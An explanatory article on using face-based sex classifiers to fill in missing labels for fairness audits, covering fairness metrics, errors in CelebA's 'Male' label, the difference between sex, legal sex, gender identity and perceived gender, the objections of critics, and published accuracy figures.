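# Inferring Sex and Other Protected Attributes from Faces, and Its Reliability in Fairness Audits

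## What is inferred from a face and how an audit uses it

An attribute classifier is a model that predicts a characteristic of a person, such as sex, from an image of their face. On common collections of photographs, researchers report accuracies of about 92 to 99 per cent for sex. Such models are sometimes used in fairness audits, which test whether another system treats groups of people differently. Many audits concern a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which discrimination law or policy forbids certain unequal treatment. An audit by sex has to sort people into women and men, but their sex was often not recorded. An attribute classifier can supply the missing labels.

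For example, a company that makes a smile detector might want to know whether it works equally well for women and men. The detector is software that labels a photograph "smiling" or "not smiling". The company has thousands of test photographs, each labeled by a person as smiling or not, but no record of the sex of the people in them. Below, the smile detector is the audited model, and the attribute classifier is separate software that the auditor brings in.

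Some evidence suggests that smile detectors may perform differently across groups. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a smile detector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's sex label records how a person looked to somebody else, as Park and He (2026) note in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. The detector missed men's smiles more often than women's, and when it classified a face as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), researchers altered other attributes of synthetic faces while leaving the mouth nearly the same, and some of their smile detector's classifications still changed.

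Mitchell and colleagues could break down their results by sex because CelebA comes with a sex label. The label is one of the dataset's attractions for fairness research. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 500 articles and found that CelebA was the seventh most used dataset and the only set of face photographs among the top nine. The company in the example has no sex label in its data.

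### Why the record is missing

Most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some of these gaps are deliberate.

Rules sometimes forbid organizations from recording a person's sex. American mortgage lenders must record an applicant's sex, but other consumer lenders may do so only in narrow circumstances, such as testing themselves for discrimination, as Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) explain in *Awareness in Practice*. The Federal Reserve Board twice considered loosening that restriction but declined, partly because it feared that lenders would use the data to discriminate. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied candidates on a job site that, for a similar reason, held gender for only some of them: it did not want recruiters to take gender into account.

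Elsewhere the obstacles to collecting this information are less strict. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Privacy teams told them to collect only what a product needs, and an audit rarely counted as a need. Lawyers worried that a company that found discrimination and had no plan to fix it would have created evidence against itself. One consultant doubted that any company would interrupt millions of existing users with a pop-up asking their gender. One social media team asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, and they said no because they suspected the company would use the information to decide what to show them.

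Data on sex is less scarce than data on race, though. Nearly all the companies in those interviews that collected their own data had gender and age. Outside consultants and firms that sell software to other firms had almost no demographic data, and a maker of smile detectors could easily be one of those firms. Other datasets lack these attributes because their makers had another purpose in mind. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, cite a public set of chest X-rays that dozens of radiologists annotated for pneumonia, and that its makers released without age, sex or race.

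The most direct option for an auditor in this position is to ask the people in the photographs, if they are still reachable and willing to answer. Another is to have human labellers sort the photographs by eye. Bogen and colleagues note that American mortgage lenders may judge an applicant's sex by visual observation when the applicant declines to state it. Labellers supply perceived gender, the category an observer assigns to a person from appearance, which may differ from the person's sex or gender identity. First names can also help where they are available. The auditors of the job site counted labels in about 600,000 pairs of names and self-reported genders, then gave each remaining candidate the most common label for that name. Test photographs usually have no names attached, so for the smile detector the practical substitute for human labellers is an attribute classifier.

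People disagree about whether anyone should make this substitution. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that every automated guess at a person's gender is illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's own authority over what they are. They also argue that such guesses, aggregated over many people, can still validly measure discrimination against women. They compare this to a woman who walks into a conference room full of apparent men and notices something real without knowing how anyone there identifies. They conclude that auditors should infer gender only where the audit brings a benefit that no other reasonable method can, and should report only aggregates. Similarly, some of the practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable stating the share of women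 in a dataset than labeling each person.

### From a photograph to a label

Building an attribute classifier starts with a large set of images that have already been labeled for the attribute, by a person or by other means. Developers use these reference labels to train the classifier and, on images held back from training, to score it. A reference label can be wrong, and a correct output is then scored as an error.

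Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) documented the whole process in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which labelled the people in some 400 million web images. They first ran a detector that drew a box around each person it found, producing about 277 million boxes. These boxes covered whole bodies; a face classifier uses a face detector instead, but the process is otherwise much the same. They then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic labels matched human ones less than 90 per cent of the time. About 200 million boxes remained. Cropping matters because a loose box can contain two people of different sexes, or nobody.

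For training, they sampled three million boxes and had three general-purpose vision-language models sort each one into "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They kept 100,000 images, 25,000 per category. All three models had to agree on the category, except for some "mixed" images, where two were enough. The reference labels therefore came from other models, and people checked the results only afterwards.

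The network turns each cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its visual features. A final layer turns the embedding into a score for each category. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the reference labels and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the mismatch. Two categories need only a single score, say between 0 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The classifier then outputs "woman" if the score is above a threshold, here 0.5, and "man" otherwise. Papers often call this inferred label a proxy. The threshold is adjustable, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 will correct the labels of some men wrongly labelled as women but also label more women as men.

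The final classifier was 97.2 per cent accurate on held-out images from the same pool, and 95 and 90 per cent accurate on two other collections where it chose only between female and male. The first figure is inflated because the test images had passed the same agreement filter as the training images, which excluded most pictures that the three models disagreed on. Two people then checked 648 of the labels and found no women labelled as men or men labelled as women. They disagreed with the classifier over images that it had labelled male or female but they thought were unclear or mixed. In some of these, the classifier had relied on the clothes of a person who was mostly hidden.

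Few auditors need to build their own face-analysis tools. Commercial services accept a photograph and return "male" or "female", with no category for "unclear". Amazon's also returns a smile label with a confidence score. *Two-Face* (2021) is an outside audit of several such services.

A single accuracy figure hides which people the classifier gets wrong. A two-by-two table shows it. The numbers here are invented, for a test set of 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

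| Reference label | Inferred label: woman | Inferred label: man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 960 | 40 |
| Man | 20 | 980 |

Overall accuracy is 1,940 out of 2,000, or 97 per cent. The rows give the error rate for each class. The classifier labels 4 per cent of women as men and 2 per cent of men as women. The columns show who ends up in each labelled group, which often matters more for an audit. Of the 980 people labelled as women, 20 are men, or about 2 per cent.

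The column figures depend on the mix of women and men. If the same classifier, with the same two error rates, is applied to 100 women and 1,900 men, it labels 96 of the women correctly and 38 of the men as women, so 28 per cent of the group labelled "women" are men. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 97.9 per cent.

### What "equally well" means

The company's question can be made precise in several ways, which can give different answers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out three that are in common use. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the truth (1 if the person is smiling) and Ŷ the audited model's output (1 if it reports a smile). Suppose for now that the auditor knows everyone's sex, and that the test set has 1,000 women, of whom 600 are smiling, and 1,000 men, of whom 400 are. The detector reports a smile for 570 of the smiling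 women and 360 of the smiling men. It also wrongly reports a smile for 20 of the 400 unsmiling women and 60 of the 600 unsmiling men.

Demographic parity is the condition that the model gives a positive output equally often to each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

The detector reports a smile for (570 + 20) / 1,000 = 59 per cent of women and (360 + 60) / 1,000 = 42 per cent of men, a gap of 17 percentage points. (A gap, throughout, is the difference between two groups in some rate.)

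Equal opportunity looks only at people who really are smiling, and requires the true positive rate, the share of them that the model catches, to be the same:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

Here that is 570 / 600 = 95 per cent against 360 / 400 = 90 per cent, a gap of 5 points.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the equation must hold for Y = 0 as well as Y = 1. The detector reports a smile for 20 / 400 = 5 per cent of unsmiling women and 60 / 600 = 10 per cent of unsmiling men. It fails both requirements, with higher error rates for men among both smiling and unsmiling people.

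Demographic parity is a poor test of a smile detector. A perfect detector would report smiles for 60 per cent of these women and 40 per cent of these men, a gap of 20 points, which is larger than the flawed detector's 17. Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true rates differ between groups, whereas equalized odds always permits it. Women probably do smile more than men in photographs. *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media* (2019) reports an average smile score of 55.6 for women and 42.8 for men on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores came from a commercial service, Face++, so uneven errors in its smile estimates could have produced part of the difference, but earlier studies of other media also found women smiling more. Demographic parity makes more sense where the output is a benefit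 such as a loan, and where an auditor may have no trustworthy record of who deserved it.

### Comparing groups and counting people

An auditor who lacks A substitutes the inferred label and does the same calculation. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up with two separate datasets. The first contains faces labelled by sex and is used to train the attribute classifier. The second contains faces labelled by whether the person is smiling and is used to test the audited model. The attribute classifier predicts sex for the faces in the second dataset, so the true positive rate that the auditor reports for women is the rate among smiling people whom the classifier labelled as women.

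This is one of two tasks for which auditors use inferred sex. The other is counting what share of the people in a set of images are women, which requires only the sex labels, not a model to audit or the truth about who is smiling. Girrbach and colleagues counted women and men in web images used to train other systems. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) applied FairFace, a widely used attribute classifier, to faces that eight image generators produced. Others have measured the screen time of women and men in films. A generated face has no person behind it, so there is no sex or gender identity to get wrong, and Dong and Wang point out that only perceived gender can be measured for such faces.

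The same errors affect counts and comparisons between groups differently. In the table above, the classifier mislabels 60 people but still counts 980 women where there are 1,000, because the 20 men labeled as women offset 20 of the 40 women labeled as men. A mediocre classifier can therefore give a nearly correct count, while a good one can give a badly wrong count if women are rare in the images. Offsetting errors do not help a comparison between groups, because the smile detector's result for each mislabeled person is still counted in the wrong group.

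How accurately an audit measures a disparity depends on how many people the classifier mislabels, which people they are, and whether the audited model tends to fail on the same ones. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven classifiers to infer sex from census records and used each to estimate how unequally an income-predicting model treated women and men. The true gap was 11.5 points. The least accurate classifier, at 82.7 per cent, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points, while another, at 83.8 per cent, gave 20.5. Face classifiers make far fewer errors than these did, which leaves less room for distortion.

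The central question is when a classifier is accurate enough for an audit. A second is what else it could be used for. A classifier that can sort a company's test photographs by sex or another protected attribute can also sort its customers, or people passing a camera, without their consent. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a model built only for internal evaluation may end up in wider use.

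## Sex, gender and what a face dataset's label records

An attribute classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so an auditor who uses one needs to know what those labels mean. "Male" and "female" can refer to at least four different things.

Sex is a biological category based on traits such as chromosomes and reproductive organs. Some people are born with traits that do not fit neatly into male or female. A doctor or midwife usually records a baby's sex at birth after looking at the genitals. Legal sex is the category on official documents such as a birth certificate or passport. Many countries let people change it, and some offer a third marker, usually X. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Perceived gender is an observer's judgement of a person's gender from their appearance.

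For most people all four agree. In Canada's 2021 census, about one person in 300 aged 15 or over was transgender or non-binary. A classifier could therefore be more than 99 per cent accurate under any of the four meanings and still be wrong about every transgender and non-binary person, so a high accuracy cannot show which meaning the classifier has learned. The meanings come apart in harder cases:

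| Person | Sex | Legal sex | Gender identity | Perceived gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender woman | Male at birth; treatment can change some traits | Male or female, depending on the country and on whether she has changed it | Woman | Depends on the photograph and the observer |
| Non-binary person | Usually female or male | Usually female or male; X in some countries | Not simply a man or a woman | Usually man or woman |
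| Man in stage make-up | Male | Male | Man | Possibly woman |
| Infant | Usually female or male | As on the birth certificate | None stated yet | A guess, often from clothes |

The man in stage make-up is the simplest case. Only his appearance changes between photographs, but an observer might label him "man" in one and "woman" in the next. Perceived gender depends on the photograph and the observer, while the other three are attributes of the person. The infant has a definite sex and legal sex, but its face gives little evidence of either.

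Scoring a classifier on a photograph of the transgender woman requires deciding which column to treat as correct. If the classifier outputs "man", it is wrong about her gender identity, may be wrong about her legal sex, and matches the sex on her first birth certificate. If the label is meant to record gender identity, a classifier that can output only "man" or "woman" cannot classify the non-binary person correctly.

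### CelebA and its labellers

CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs on which Mitchell and colleagues tested their smile detector, comes with little information about these choices. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* to train a network that predicts facial attributes. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022). Each image has 40 yes/no attributes, including "Eyeglasses", "Pointy Nose" and "Attractive".

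Even the number of people is approximate. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes celebrities whose photographs are split across several spellings of a name, and different celebrities who are merged into one identity, such as the actresses Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones.

One of the 40 attributes is "Male". There is no "Female" attribute, so an image of a woman is labelled false for "Male". There is also no value for "uncertain", so labellers had to label any face they could not place as male or not male.

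Liu and colleagues write that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling, but they don't describe its instructions or staff. In a footnote in the same paper, about the assumption that each picture has one dominant face, they write instead that "users" supplied the attribute tags.

A later, more detailed account describes the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who worked for three months. Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe (2017) got it from Ziwei Liu, the dataset's lead author, in about a dozen emails exchanged in June and July 2017. They reported it in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?*, a study of how software judges beauty. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018), a paper on generating fairer training data, repeats the account from that study as a further description of the labelling company. Liu was well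 placed to know, but the whole account rests on that one correspondence, some three years after the dataset was made.

Böhlen and colleagues also suggest that errors were unsurprising because the labellers were rushed, at about 70 images an hour each, but their own figures imply fewer than six an hour, or roughly four yes/no decisions a minute. Dividing 202,599 images among 50 people gives each of them about 4,050, and three months of eight-hour days, seven days a week, is about 720 hours. The higher pace would fit only if about a dozen people had labelled each image, which none of these accounts mentions.

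Sources also disagree about who labelled a second, smaller dataset, which Liu and colleagues released alongside CelebA with the same 40 attributes. Liu and colleagues credit the same labelling company. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) states that Liu and colleagues derived the labels automatically, by rounding existing numerical scores to yes or no. This is a reason to be careful with one-line descriptions of how a dataset was labelled, though it does not show that CelebA's own labels were generated automatically.

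Researchers have filled the gap in the documentation with their own assumptions. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies CelebA's "Male" attribute, along with "Eyeglasses", as objective, meaning not open to personal interpretation. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) says it is unclear whether the label means sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. It assumes gender expression, in the sense of socially perceived gender, because a company labelled the images. Park and He interpret the label the same way.

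The second reading is much better supported. In every account of hand labelling, the labellers worked from photographs. They may have recognised some of the celebrities and used what they knew, but nothing suggests that anyone consulted the celebrities or their documents. It is therefore safest to read "Male" in CelebA as perceived gender. A classifier trained on it learns to predict which gender labellers like these would perceive in a face.

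### How reliable the "Male" label is

Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels in three ways.

Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes, looking only at cropped faces, to test how consistently people can assign them. They disagreed about "Male" on 23 images (2.3 per cent), making it one of only 12 attributes to reach 95 per cent agreement. For "High Cheekbones" they disagreed on 512 images, roughly as often as if each had tossed a coin.

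Next they checked whether CelebA's released labels are consistent. The same photograph often appears in the dataset more than once, with different cropping or brightness. The researchers used face-recognition software to find very similar pairs filed under the same person, then checked these by eye, which left 5,068 duplicate pairs. The released "Male" labels conflicted on 12 of them. If the same mix of labels had been assigned at random, about 2,500 pairs would have conflicted. No other attribute came as close to perfect consistency. The 12 conflicts also show that nobody gave each celebrity one sex and copied it to all of that person's photographs.

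Finally, they estimated how often the released labels are wrong. For each released value, two people labelled at least 500 images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the truth. CelebA's label was wrong for 1 of 563 images labelled not male (0.18 per cent) and 21 of 500 labelled male (4.20 per cent).

These last two figures are shares of the images with a given label, not error rates for women and men. In the duplicate pairs, about 44 per cent of images are labelled "male". If that holds across the dataset, about 3 per cent of the women in CelebA are labelled as men, about 0.2 per cent of the men are labelled as women, and about 2 per cent of all the labels are wrong.

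The imbalance is probably real, since chance alone is very unlikely to produce 21 errors on one side and 1 on the other. The exact rate is less certain. With 21 errors in 500, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 6 per cent. The imbalance also fits a broader pattern reported in *MAAD-Face* (2020), for which Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues had three people check 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for each CelebA attribute. They judged 85 per cent of the labels correct overall, and most of the wrong ones were "yes" labels.

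The size of the error is less certain. Wu and colleagues' annotators saw cropped faces, while the original labellers may have seen whole pictures, with hair, clothes and other clues. Wu and colleagues suggest this explains apparent errors in attributes such as "Wearing Necktie", and it might explain some of the 21 too. Their estimate of about 2 per cent is also close to the rate at which their two annotators first disagreed, so some of these faces may be ambiguous.

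*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* describes CelebA's gender and age labels as often incorrect. That criticism fits age better than sex, since Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about "Young" on 169 of 1,000 images.

For an audit of a smile detector, the sex label is more dependable than the smiling label. The annotators disagreed about "Smiling" on 141 images, six times as many as for "Male", and the released "Smiling" labels conflicted on 196 duplicate pairs.

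### Consistency, validity and measured accuracy

A label is consistent if repeated labelling gives the same answer, and valid if it records what the auditor wants to know. A consistent label can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale can always read three kilograms too high.

Wu and colleagues mostly measured consistency. Two annotators who look at the same face use the same cues, such as hair, make-up and the shape of the jaw. If a transgender woman looks like a man to one of them, she will probably look like a man to the other, so their agreement is no evidence of her gender identity or the sex on her passport. Matching labels on duplicate photographs say even less about whether a label is correct, because the two images contain the same cues. Even the estimated error rate is only the rate at which CelebA's labels differ from the consensus of two more observers.

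The gap between consistency and validity is smaller for perceived gender, because agreement among observers is direct evidence of how a face looks to them. But their impressions may depend on who they are. The impressions of 50 young adults in China might differ from those of employers in Brazil, particularly for faces and hairstyles that one group rarely sees.

Label errors also limit what a measured accuracy can show. A classifier that always agreed with Wu and colleagues' consensus would score only about 98 per cent against CelebA's released labels, because about 2 per cent of those labels are wrong. Given the small number of errors counted, this ceiling could be anywhere from about 97 to 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues reported 98 per cent for their network on "Male" in 2014. At that level it is hard to use these labels to tell an excellent classifier from a perfect one, and a classifier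 that scored well above the ceiling would have to be reproducing some of CelebA's mistakes.

A classifier that made no errors would also look biased, because it would disagree with the reference label on 4.2 per cent of the images labelled male and on 0.18 per cent of the others. A tester who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that it misclassifies men more than 20 times as often as women.

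Label errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. Wu and colleagues showed this with the attribute "Mouth Slightly Open", for which about 21 per cent of the "no" labels were wrong. They corrected the labels and trained four kinds of network on each version. Networks trained on the released labels scored about 94 per cent when tested on those labels, but only 85 or 86 per cent when tested on the corrected ones. They had learned the labellers' mistakes, which were marked correct when the test labels contained the same mistakes. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored about 95 per cent.

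The effect is in the same direction for "Male" but must be much smaller, because that label has far fewer errors. For example, if CelebA's labellers tended to label women with short hair "male", a classifier trained on CelebA could learn to do the same, and its score on CelebA's test images would not reveal the problem.

### Labels that shift with perceived gender

An audit that uses CelebA usually needs a second label, for the outcome. Some outcome labels depend on the person's perceived gender. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* shows examples of men labelled "Young" who look older than women labelled not young. The labellers seem to have applied different standards of youth to men and women.

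Park and He examined this for "Attractive" across all 202,599 images. They grouped the other 39 attributes into seven bundles by how often they occur together. One bundle combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling. Another combines grey hair, facial hair, a double chin, glasses and neckties with "Male" itself. They assigned each image to the bundle for which it had the largest share of the attributes, and used a regression to compare how often labellers called women and men in each bundle attractive.

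In the youthful bundle, the estimated chance of receiving the label was 75 per cent for women and 28 per cent for men. In the older, more masculine bundle, it was 6 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men. Women received the label more often overall, but their estimated chance fell by 69 percentage points between the two bundles, compared with 18 for men. Few women fell into the second bundle, so the estimate for them is imprecise, and images in the same bundle can differ in many ways. The result is consistent with a double standard among the labellers, but it does not prove that they would have judged otherwise identical faces differently.

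This matters for audits because equal opportunity and equalized odds both treat the outcome label as correct. Sattigeri and colleagues used "Attractive" as a stand-in for a decision such as hiring, with "Male" as the protected attribute. Before correction, their classifier missed 42 per cent of the men whom the labellers had called attractive and 12 per cent of the women. Closing that gap would make the classifier match the labellers' judgements equally well for women and men, but it would also reproduce any difference in the standards the labellers applied to each.

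Park and He report a correlation of −0.79 between the labels "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick", and of −0.67 between "Male" and "Heavy Makeup". A correlation of −1 would mean that every image had exactly one of the two labels. The labellers need not have judged sex by make-up to produce these correlations, since famous women usually wear it when professionals photograph them. But a network trained on these images can use lipstick as a shortcut, and it would then misclassify the man in stage make-up.

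### The case against inferring gender from a face

Some human-computer interaction researchers argue that software should not infer sex or gender from faces at all. Their argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition. About 95 per cent treated gender as having two values, about 72 per cent treated it as unchanging, and most treated it as a physical property. Keyes objects that defining gender this way excludes transgender people from the start. If a person's gender depends on their own account of who they are, measuring their face cannot determine it.

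A photograph is not grounds for rejecting what a person says about their own gender identity. Appearance and gender identity match for most people, so a guess from a face is usually correct, but it should not be treated as a fact about a particular person. This objection is much weaker against a label explicitly defined as "looks like a woman to most observers".

Commercial services return one of two gender labels, so they are wrong about every non-binary person, however good their training. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) found that the services they tested also did worse on transgender people than on others. Calling the label "perceived gender" does not solve the problem, because observers are sometimes unsure and a classifier with two outputs cannot record their doubt. Adding an "unclear" category, as Girrbach and colleagues did for web images, records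 the doubt but still does not identify anyone as non-binary.

An audit that compares "women" with "men" cannot detect that a system treats non-binary people badly, because the labels put them in one of those two groups. It can also miss mistreatment of transgender people, because there are too few of them to change the group averages much.

The last premise is that errors do harm. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people about the technology and found their attitudes overwhelmingly negative. Many transgender people are already often labelled as the wrong gender, which is painful, and a machine could repeat this at scale while appearing objective. Participants also worried about their safety if such systems controlled access to places or exposed them as transgender.

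How far this applies depends on what happens to the label. A gate that uses it to deny a transgender woman entry harms her directly. An audit that labels 10,000 test photographs, computes two rates and deletes the labels never shows her one, but it may still do some harm. Park and He note that such classifications can reinforce the assumption that identity is visible. The premises therefore make a strong case against showing individuals an inferred gender or acting on it, and a weaker case against aggregate measurement. Dong and Wang reach a similar conclusion.

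### When perceived gender is the right variable

The main reply to the critics is that people who discriminate often know only a person's appearance. An employer who rejects a woman's application because of her photograph has not checked her birth certificate or asked about her gender identity. An auditor measuring that kind of discrimination needs to know how she appeared to the employer.

Airbnb's study of race is the best-known example. Hosts on the rental site could see a guest's name and often a profile photograph when they decided whether to accept a booking. In a field experiment published in 2017, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent hosts requests from invented guests who differed only in their names. Requests with distinctively African American names were about 16 per cent less likely to be accepted than those with distinctively white names. Because the invented guests had no actual race,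 the hosts could only have been responding to the race they inferred.

In 2020 Airbnb began to measure whether its guests' booking success differed by perceived race, in a project developed with the civil rights group Color Of Change. It gave first names and profile photographs to an outside partner, which labelled each guest's perceived race, and did not ask guests to state their own. Airbnb anonymised the data so that its analysts could compare groups without learning how the partner had labelled any individual. In 2022 it reported that American guests perceived as white booked successfully 94.1 per cent of the time, and guests perceived as Black 91.4 per cent.

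Perceived race is arguably better than stated race for measuring discrimination by hosts. Suppose a guest identifies as Black, but most hosts read the guest's name and photograph as white. Hosts who discriminate against Black guests will accept this guest, and counting the acceptance under "Black" would make the discrimination look smaller than it is.

The reply holds only if the labellers perceive roughly what the decision-makers perceived. Airbnb's partner used the same kinds of clue as the hosts, a name and a photograph. Labels based on a cropped face would have left out the name, which the field experiment had shown to matter. A classifier trained on CelebA would be even further from what the hosts perceived, because it reproduces one group's judgements of celebrity photographs.

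The smile detector is close to the Airbnb case because it can respond only to what is visible in an image. If the company wants to know whether its detector works equally well on faces that look female and faces that look male, perceived gender is the right variable. But to promise customers that the product works equally well for women and men, the company needs to know people's gender identity, which it can learn only by asking them. Any audit of how a system treats transgender or non-binary people also needs this information.

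Legal sex is the right variable when a rule or price depends on a document, such as when a pension scheme sets different retirement ages for women and men. The auditor should use the scheme's own records in that case. Sex matters when the body affects the result, as it might for a model that reads chest X-rays, because breast tissue can change the image. Even sex recorded at birth may be too coarse for auditing such a model, since hormone treatment can alter the relevant anatomy.

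An auditor who needs one of these other three and has only photographs can still use an inferred label, but it is then subject to two kinds of error. The classifier may wrongly predict how people would perceive a face, and that perception may differ from the fact the auditor needs. More training data of the same kind can reduce only the first kind of error. The second falls mainly on transgender and non-binary people, and on anyone else whose appearance observers tend to misread.

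## How accurately classifiers recover sex from faces

Published scores for attribute classifiers come from different photographs and different reference labels, so an auditor cannot assume that the classifier with the highest score is the best one.

### The reported figures

Liu and colleagues reported 98 per cent accuracy for "Male" when they released CelebA, one of the oldest figures still cited. *Face Attribute Prediction Using Off-the-Shelf CNN Features* (2016) reprints it in a table of all 40 attributes. Before using any attribute labels, Liu and colleagues trained part of their network to tell some 8,000 people apart, and found that units inside it had come to respond to sex, race and age. Accuracy on the attributes dropped when they skipped this stage. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, trained a newer network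 on CelebA and got much the same score.

Many auditors use a classifier that someone else trained. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, took theirs from DeepFace, an open-source library for face analysis. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used FairFace to audit two image datasets, one of celebrities and one of computer-generated faces.

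CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can classify faces by sex without any sex labels. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions to predict which caption goes with which image. In this method, called zero-shot classification, a user writes one caption for a man and one for a woman and picks the one that CLIP matches more closely to the photograph. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested it on most of CelebA. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested it on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution selection from CelebA. Their classifiers, including CLIP, had accuracies of 84 to 98.7 per cent. The best one they trained themselves reached about 97, so the 98.7 is presumably CLIP's. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*,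 used Adience, a collection of ordinary people's photographs from Flickr.

The highest scores come from combining these methods. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) used large pre-trained models, including CLIP, to turn faces into embeddings, then trained a small classifier on the embeddings. Their photographs came from AgeDB, which shows well-known people at different ages.

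Multimodal chat models can also answer a written question about a photograph. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four of these models, all released in 2025, on two editions of Casual Conversations, Meta's video collections, whose participants stated their own gender.

| Classifier | Test images | Reference label | Accuracy (%) | Source |
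|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CelebA | CelebA test set | CelebA's | 98 | Liu and colleagues, 2014 |
| DeepFace | CelebA | CelebA's | 92.55 | Zhu and colleagues, 2022 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 162,770 from CelebA | CelebA's | 98 | *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, 2023 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | CelebA-HQ | CelebA's | 98.7 | Teo and colleagues, 2023 |
| Network trained on CelebA | CelebA test set | CelebA's | 98.4 | Krishnan, 2025 |
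| FairFace | 1,500 from CelebA | Majority of three annotators | 97.17 | Lafargue and colleagues, 2025 |
| FairFace | 10,000 generated faces | Majority of three annotators | 94.46 | Lafargue and colleagues, 2025 |
| Small classifiers on embeddings | AgeDB, at least 345 people | AgeDB's | About 99.9 for most models | Sony and colleagues, 2025 |
| FairFace | Chicago Face Database (studio portraits) | Stated by the people shown | 97.0 | *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 2026 |
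| CLIP, zero-shot | 11,299 from Adience | Adience's | 92.17 to 95.54 | Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Casual Conversations 1 and 2, 120 images per sex | Stated by the people shown | 96.7 and 97.5 | Elobaid, 2026 |
| Gemma 3n | Same | Same | 98.8 and 94.4 | Elobaid, 2026 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | Same | Same | 95.9 and 95.0 | Elobaid, 2026 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Same | Same | 95.4 and 48.8 | Elobaid, 2026 |

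In the rows with self-stated labels, classifiers that work from appearance match the labels women and men give themselves about 95 to 99 per cent of the time, with one exception.

Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model from Microsoft, scored 95.4 per cent on the first edition of Casual Conversations but did no better than chance on the second. The other three models stayed above 94 per cent on both, so harder faces probably don't explain the drop. An auditor who had tested Phi-4 only on the first edition would have had no warning of it. The other three models' scores are too close to rank them, because with 240 images a score near 97 per cent is uncertain by about two points either way.

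### Why the figures are not interchangeable

FairFace scores 4.6 points higher than DeepFace on CelebA, but the two scores use different reference labels. Zhu and colleagues compared DeepFace's output with CelebA's own labels, about 2 per cent of which are wrong, while Lafargue and colleagues had three people relabel the photographs to score FairFace. CelebA's labelling errors could therefore explain up to about 2 of the 4.6 points. The rest probably reflects real differences between the two classifiers, or in how each finds and crops a face.

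Wrong reference labels, rather than a tendency to mistake men for women, may also explain most of CLIP's apparent errors on CelebA. CLIP's classifications matched nearly all of the "not male" labels but only 96 per cent of the "male" ones. By Wu and colleagues' count, about 4 per cent of the "male" labels are wrong, and almost none of the "not male" labels are. CLIP was not trained on CelebA's labels, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reproduce their mistakes. It may have classified many of the mismatched photographs correctly, but only re-examining them could confirm this.

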